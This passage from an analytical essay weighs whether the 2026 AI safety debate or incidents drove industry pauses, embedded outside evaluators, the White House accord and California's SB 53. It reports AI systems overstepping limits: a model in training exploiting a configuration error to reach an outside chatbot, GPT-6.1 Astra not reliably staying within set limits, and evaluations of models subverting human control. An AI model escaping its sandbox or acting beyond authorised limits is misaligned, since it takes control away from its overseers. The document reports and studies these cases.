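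A second pause followed in September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also set its own agents to attack its training systems, and Business Standard reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds that the company has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

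Incidents explain most of these changes in practice, just as airlines ground planes after a crash even without a public debate about aviation safety. But the AI debate helped determine which test results counted as alarming. Researchers had urged companies for years to decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" at the Critical level until strong safeguards were in place. Without such a threshold, Astra's test results might have been mainly a selling point. OpenAI still began releasing Astra on 3 September, after a delay of weeks.

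### A letter, an essay and the outside evaluators

Also in July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Sanders describes it as a call for the international community to create a "pause button", and quotes its warning of a "real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. No government had adopted such a mechanism by early December. The clearest sign of the letter's influence is the word "pacing", which OpenAI and Amodei both later used. But the break-in happened in the same month, so the timing doesn't establish whether the letter or the break-in influenced them.

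In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. This is the clearest case of an argument leading to a promise, although incidents and internal dissent had already made such promises more likely. NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned a few days earlier, warning that AI could kill everyone.

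Anthropic acted on the promise first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of OpenAI's assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

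| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with office space and internal access; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
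| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Amodei's essay probably only partly explains METR's access. If METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before their report of 5 November, as Mother Jones says, they must have started by about 20 August, three weeks before Amodei published the essay. METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during the previous year. The essay seems to have deepened an existing arrangement and made it harder to abandon.

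Argument had a more specific effect on the rules for what outside evaluators may publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. It can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question any redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. No incident involved publication rights, so persuasion is the most likely cause of this change. The change has limits, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks in METR's November report, and the companies still choose their own evaluators.

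OpenAI's terms are weaker. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

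Mowshowitz also writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted yielding to political pressure. ITPro bases this on OpenAI's statement that the assessments "also support" its commitments under an accord with the White House, which is hardly an admission of being forced. The same article reports that California sued OpenAI that week, citing 80 incidents that it says show a loss of control. The lawsuit can't have caused the agreements, because OpenAI was already negotiating with evaluators in October, but the threat of legal action may have contributed to them.

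### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

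The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met with the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date. In early December the accord was still a set of promises, but the deadlines made it easier to tell whether the companies were keeping them.

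The accord followed both incidents and argument. Crowell & Moring note that safety concerns and calls for regulation had been mounting, and that the White House "apparently went in the other direction" by endorsing what Trump called self-policing. If Congress would otherwise have done nothing, the debate produced a modest gain. But if the accord headed off a binding law, the campaign for regulation helped bring about a page of promises instead. Anthropic and OpenAI have already brought in evaluators, so the accord adds more for the other signatories, if they follow through.

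The administration is also considering a mandatory rule for AI companies. On 4 October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, until around 1 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that a task force without authority from Congress is not a lasting strategy.

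### A law that came before the break-ins

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is better evidence that argument alone can change the rules, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies that train the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties, and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers.

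The law came out of a long public argument. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to be able to shut down their models and to undergo yearly outside audits. Much of the industry opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 largely around those recommendations. No AI disaster occurred in between, and a legislature would probably not have written a law about catastrophic risk without years of warnings about it.

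SB 53 requires fairly little, however. The leading companies were already publishing safety plans when it passed. The law makes it harder for a company to break the promises in its plan secretly, but it doesn't require strong promises, and a company may weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with the strictest duties.

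State AI laws also depend on whether the federal government allows them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after governors, parents' groups and musicians had objected. Their arguments clearly succeeded, though this was more a victory for people worried about children and copyright than for those worried about extinction. But in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

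### A promise that competition removed

In 2023 Anthropic said that it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Sanders quotes this in his August letter and accuses the companies of betraying their commitments. Anthropic had already dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

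Anthropic's removal of its promise to stop is the strongest single piece of evidence against the debate's influence. People who took the arguments for caution seriously founded the company, and its promise had been the most explicit. It removed the promise before the summer's incidents, which might have made it harder to keep. Anthropic could argue that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful companies, and it may be right. In that case, the arguments for caution could not change what the company was prepared to do, even though it accepted them.

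Governments compete too. Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce* (2026) reports that Trump does not share the fears about AI and says its development can't be slowed. Clayton, whose task force is considering mandatory reporting, said that the government should be informed but is "not holding people back". Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so when Trump says that nobody can slow AI down, he is partly announcing his own decision not to slow it.

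### Can anyone change AI's path?

Some people think competition largely determines how AI will develop. Longview's "Scouts" come close to this view when they give up on stopping AI and ask society to prepare. Several companies know how to build advanced systems, investors will fund them, and neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to come second. If one company stops, its customers and researchers can go elsewhere.

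A company that pauses alone can't delay the first arrival of a dangerous ability by more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the leading company would develop the ability in month 12 and its rival in month 15. If only the leader pauses for six months, the rival gets there first in month 15, so the delay is three months. A two-year pause by the leader would add nothing to that. If both pause for six months, the delay is six months. A pause by the second-place company alone doesn't delay the first arrival at all. Anthropic's revised policy fits this reasoning, since it leaves room for a pause mainly when the company is ahead.

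The calculation assumes that rivals carry on as before. They may speed up if investors move money to them, or slow down if they depend on the leader's published research. They may also copy the leader's restraint. Altman did so, at least in words, on the day Amodei published his essay.

People who think AI's path is still open point out that it depends on few decisions. Training the most advanced models requires huge data centres of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A handful of companies and two or three governments could therefore slow everyone down if they agreed to, and the size of the data centres would make them easier for inspectors to find. The United States has used this concentration to restrict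 China's access to chips since 2022. That shows a government can obstruct a rival's developers, which is much easier politically than restraining its own.

Believing that AI development is inevitable can also help make it happen. Warnings about AI helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues later left, largely over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

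The debate's largest effect so far may be that it brought forward the competition between AI companies. Google had the researchers and the money to build a system like ChatGPT, and its researchers had published the underlying design in 2017, so someone would probably have released one before long. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google to rush out its own chatbot. If the debate brought that competition forward by even a year, it changed AI's timing more than all the pauses of 2026 did, and it sped AI up, which most of the people giving the warnings wanted to avoid.

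### What would tell the two views apart

An 11-day pause to repair a security hole is about equally likely on either view, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It would be far more informative if a company spent six months holding back a model that worked and would make money, while a rival released a similar one and took its customers. Suppose the chance of this happening in the next few years is 30% if companies can choose what they do, and 5% if competition decides it for them. Someone who starts with even odds would then move to about 86% in favour of choice if it happened. If it didn't, they would move only to about 42%, because such a delay would be uncommon on either view. These probabilities are invented, but any plausible ones would make a costly delay much stronger evidence than its absence.

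Britain set a precedent for such a sacrifice when it gave up the slave trade while its competitors' sugar output more than tripled. Early proposals for controlling nuclear weapons were never tested in this way because neither side agreed to go first.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest so far to a case of the debate changing what a company did. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, and on 18 November it still described the model as held back, while Anthropic was selling a model released in September. But a company with no interest in the safety debate might have made the same decision. Reuters reported that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. Customers don't want a model that takes actions they never authorised, and after the summer's break-ins, releasing one would also have been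 a legal risk. In the meantime, OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra.

For governments, the equivalent would be the United States or China keeping a binding limit on training while the other had none. If both adopted a limit, that would also show that governments can choose, but it might be hard to tell whether they did so because they were persuaded by argument or because both were frightened.

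Internal documents could help show how much the debate influenced decisions already made. California's lawsuit may bring OpenAI's messages from August into court. Before it does, people who think the debate mattered can say what they expect the messages to show, as Gill and colleagues propose for historians. Messages about liability and damaged servers would suggest that the break-in caused the pause. If managers were instead discussing the Critical threshold or their own employees' letter, the debate would deserve more of the credit.
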